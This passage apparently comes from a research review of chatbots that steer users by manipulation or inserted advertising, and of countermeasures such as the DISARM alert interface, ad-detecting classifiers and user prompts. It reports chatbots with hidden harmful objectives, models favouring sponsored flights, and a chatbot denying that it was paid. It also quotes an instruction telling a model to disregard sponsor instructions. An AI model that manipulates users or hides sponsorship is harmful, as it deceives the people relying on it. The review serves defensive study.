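| Group (30 people each) | Manipulative replies flagged | Followed the chatbot's suggestion after such replies |
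|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alerts they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four in five participants flagged nothing, and the differences in flagging between groups were not significant. Flagging is a poor measure of noticing in the two alert groups, though, because someone who has just read an alert about a reply has little reason to flag it too. Ratings given after the tasks are less affected by this problem. People with dismissible alerts received an average of about 13, yet they rated the presence of manipulative tactics at 3.1 out of 7, compared with 3.5 among people who had no help. Perhaps they disagreed with the alerts, or dismissed them without reading them.

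Dismissible alerts reduced compliance by 18 percentage points, the only significant difference from the group without help. When choosing a hotel, 50% of participants without help (15 people) took the worse deal, compared with 13% of those with dismissible alerts (four people). The alerts gave participants a reason to check the hotels, and both had Google listings where they could find relevant information.

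The researchers suggest that having to write a reply may use up attention people need to judge the message. But the two alert groups did not differ significantly, and neither did the dismissible alerts and the briefings. With 30 people per group, the experiment can't show which kind of help is best. It also can't show that people became more discerning, because the compliance measure leaves out the choices participants made after neutral replies. The alerts may have made people more reluctant to accept any suggestion.

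### Alerts that explain the tactic

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Their 488 American participants chose a topic they felt unsure about and exchanged at least seven messages with a chatbot that had a harmful hidden objective. For example, the chatbot might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

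About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used the DISARM interface, which interrupted them after the chatbot's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the type of pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve. A summary, designed like a nutrition label, counted the tactics so far.

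| | Ordinary chat | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's objective (out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trusted the chatbot's intentions (out of 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Rated the advice as biased (out of 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Rated the advice as biased after learning the objective | 5.28 | 5.85 |
| Intended to act on some of the advice (out of 7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

DISARM reduced the shift in belief by 78%, more than any warning or disclosure described so far. People also recognized more bias with it, but the bias rating doesn't show whether they could name the chatbot's objective. The researchers asked an open question about this but didn't analyze the answers for the paper.

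The people without alerts rated the advice as less biased after learning the whole truth (5.28) than DISARM users did before learning it (5.55). This may be because seeing the tactics as they occur teaches people more than a later explanation, or because people defend advice they have already accepted.

Smith and colleagues also sorted all 1,927 messages from DISARM users by how they responded to the chatbot. Users carried on without resisting in 40.5% of the messages, argued with the substance of the advice in 28.4%, and redirected the chatbot in 24.0%, for instance by asking "what are the other ways?" They challenged its motives in only 4.6%, as when one user wrote "I need objective advice, not flattery".

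These percentages can't show what the alerts changed. Roughly a third of the messages came before the first alert, and the researchers didn't classify the messages of people without alerts to compare them with. Users who resisted more tended to shift less, but they may have been harder to persuade from the start.

The 78% also comes from a tool that had access to the chatbot's plan. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and incentive to use, and DISARM drew its tags from that plan. An independent extension would have only the text. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed only moderately on 100 replies (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49), and an AI classifier barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). The coders in *AI Watchdog* agreed much more closely on whether a reply was manipulative (a kappa of 0.78), probably because its script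 called for five fairly plain tactics, while DISARM's chatbot chose among 17.

DISARM partly worked as an intent disclosure because its tags revealed the hidden incentive. The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so some of the protection may have come from its pushing less. A company's chatbot might not back off. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to false alerts about an honest one.

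### Detectors of advertising in generated answers

Advertising is a narrower target than manipulation, and researchers have had more success detecting it automatically. They train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on answers already labeled "advertisement" or "no advertisement".

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier detects advertising. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain advertising. Recall is the share of answers with advertising that the classifier flags, called the hit rate in signal detection theory. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain an advertisement, and the classifier flags 24 answers, 18 of them correctly. Its precision is 18 out of 24, or 75%, and its recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%.

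In 2024, Schmidt and colleagues built the first large collection of chatbot answers with advertisements inserted. They gathered 11,303 answers from the search chatbots YouChat and Microsoft Copilot on ten commercial topics, such as banking and vacations, then used GPT-4 to produce about 6,000 versions with an advertisement worked into one sentence. They trained two small language models on pairs of neighboring sentences, some with an advertisement and some without.

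The better of the two reached 98% precision and 97% recall on answers it had not seen. GPT-4, given instructions but no training on examples, reached only 48% precision and 77% recall. On topics missing from the training data, the small model's precision ranged from 84% to 98%. Part of its success came from recognizing how GPT-4 writes advertisements, and other models might write them differently.

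Some of its mistakes are debatable. When someone searched for JetBlue Vacations, it flagged an enthusiastic description of the company in the answer, although the researchers had inserted nothing. Schmidt and colleagues consider such predictions correct for an ad blocker because the text reads like advertising, but a user who wants to know whether somebody paid for the recommendation would call them false alarms.

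In 2026, Heineking and colleagues tested whether detectors still work when the advertising changes. They trained the detectors on a newer collection of 44,727 answers from four search engines, about 14,000 of which contained advertisements written by several models. They then produced new versions of the test advertisements, varying how openly the text promoted the product, whether it appealed to emotion or reason, and which models wrote it.

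| Detector | Precision, familiar advertising | Recall, familiar advertising | Lowest recall, new advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, word by word | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| BERT, word by word | 98.7% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 96.4% | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 97.6% | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, single sentences | 88.3% | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The two best detectors use the whole answer as context and label each word, or part of a word, as product, advertiser, other promotional text or none of these. The random forest, a much simpler program that mainly looks for telltale words, missed more than half of the advertisements in the worst case. It would run easily on a phone, but the better detectors might not.

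Precision also depends on how common advertising is. About 31% of the test answers contained an advertisement, probably far more than in ordinary conversations. The reported figures imply that ModernBERT, working word by word, wrongly flagged about 10 of the 4,316 answers without advertisements, and MiniLM about 44. If only 1% of answers contained advertising and these rates stayed the same, about four in five of ModernBERT's alerts would still be correct, but fewer than half of MiniLM's.

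An ad blocker that deletes advertisements must also identify exactly where they begin and end. The best detector marked only 69% to 82% of the product names, advertisers and promotional passages exactly right, so a blocker using it would sometimes leave part of an advertisement behind or remove useful text. These errors do less harm in an alert, because the user still has the full answer.

In both studies, the researchers inserted the advertisements into finished answers, so the results don't cover answers whose whole wording favours an advertiser. Heineking and colleagues plan to study those next. The researchers didn't give the detectors to users in either study, so it's unknown whether accurate alerts would change what people buy.

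### What a watcher misses and whom it serves

A detector that processes only one reply cannot identify the products the chatbot left out. It could flag the calorie plan for naming a single app, but a reply with one recommendation is often a concise answer. To find that a free app would do the same job, the software would need its own list of apps and prices, as well as information about what the user wants, and it would then be making recommendations itself.

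Comparisons within a reply are easier. The model behind the barking dog had instructions to look for replies that gave one option several sentences and another only one. A similar check might have caught the flat descriptions in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop. It would also flag an honest chatbot that wrote more about the book that best suited the reader, because the chatbot's reason for preferring a book can't be determined from the text alone.

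False alerts were common even in the experiment. People in the dismissible-alert group of *AI Watchdog* received an average of about four alerts on replies labeled neutral in the script, nearly a third of their total. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of such replies, so most of these alerts were probably wrong. The classifier's labels matched the script's on 92% of replies when the researchers selected it, but on only about 80% during the experiment.

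False alerts would be a bigger problem in everyday use, where manipulative replies are presumably rarer than the experiment's ten in 28. If 5% of replies were manipulative and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, users would get about five false alerts for every correct one. Research on computer security has found that people get used to repeated warnings and start to ignore them, although varying a warning's appearance slows this. The designers could make the software alert less readily, but then it would miss more manipulative replies.

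Users might also take the absence of an alert as approval, because automation bias applies to monitoring software as much as to chatbots. A user who sees no alert beside the calorie plan may feel safer installing the app than they would have without the software. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface whose alerts reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. They suggest that the software should sometimes help users leave the conversation instead. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which faulty monitors steered people away from accurate information.

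Software that warns users about steering may also serve someone's interests. Suppose the maker of the browser extension earns a commission from a rival calorie app. The extension could flag every recommendation of the twelve-dollar app but none of the rival, and users would find this hard to notice because each alert might be correct. The dog's alerts changed people's choices without measurably raising their awareness of manipulation, and the researchers warn that a company with other interests could use the same mechanism to steer people. They want independent auditors to check the warning software as well as the chatbot.

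Software that detects steering also has to read all of a user's chatbot conversations. In one survey the researchers cite, 82% of people rated these conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. People who reported more trust in AI after the experiment had also followed the chatbot's suggestions more often, so a company that monitored many conversations might learn which users are easiest to steer. The researchers therefore want the software to run on the user's device, though their prototype ran on a server. Running it on the device may reduce accuracy, since the detectors light enough for any phone were also the ones that performed worst on unfamiliar advertising.

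### Asking the chatbot, or asking another one

Users could ask a chatbot whether anyone is paying for its recommendation, but nobody seems to have tested whether this helps people detect steering. When one participant in Tang and colleagues' study asked, the chatbot denied being paid to advertise. The persuading chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was instructed not to reveal its goal, and a company could likewise instruct its chatbot not to reveal a sponsor.

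Researchers have developed ways to grade related answers. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) grades chatbots' replies when users ask whether they are an AI. Its categories include false claims to be human and evasive replies, such as a cheerful offer of help. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines a conflict of interest more directly. A user weighing a job offer asks for research on career decisions, and the model's maker is either the user's current employer or the company making the offer. The grading records whether the model mentions the conflict, denies that it matters or admits acting on it, and treats the model's private reasoning separately from the answer the user sees.

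In a similar test, researchers could ask models about sponsorship, sometimes with a sponsor in their instructions and sometimes without. Even a truthful model might answer wrongly, because it may have no information about the payment if its maker trained it to favor a product or an auction shifted its choice of words. A "no" should therefore reassure the user very little, though a "yes" would still be useful.

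Asking several chatbots the same question at least doesn't rely on one company's honesty. This, too, seems untested as an aid for users, but the flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest how it might work. With the same sponsors, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive sponsored flight 83% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 50% of the time. If their choices were independent, a user who consulted both would get conflicting recommendations half the time. Both would recommend the sponsored flight about 42% of the time, and the user might take their agreement as confirmation.

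Chatbots from different companies would often have different sponsors, which should make them disagree more. But honest chatbots also disagree, so a user who treated every disagreement as a sign of steering would raise many false alarms. Agreement can be misleading even without sponsors, because models can share a bias, such as the preference for familiar drug brands. The main benefit of a second chatbot may be that it mentions the free app, which helps the user even if they don't suspect the first one.

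The best-tested aid is a more precise request, but researchers have tested it only on models. Maier and colleagues added one of four short instructions to a simulated customer's message and measured how often ten open models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Instruction added to the request | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
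| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The last instruction combines the comparison table with a rule about price. The rule alone worked almost as well, so the table may matter less than the paper's title, *Just Ask for a Table*, suggests. Telling the model what to choose also worked far more reliably than asking it to be independent.

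In these tests, both flights were already in the conversation. Someone choosing a calorie app could ask for the cheapest one that logs meals and scans barcodes, but the chatbot would still select which apps to compare. If it left out the free one, the user would get the cheapest app on an incomplete list.
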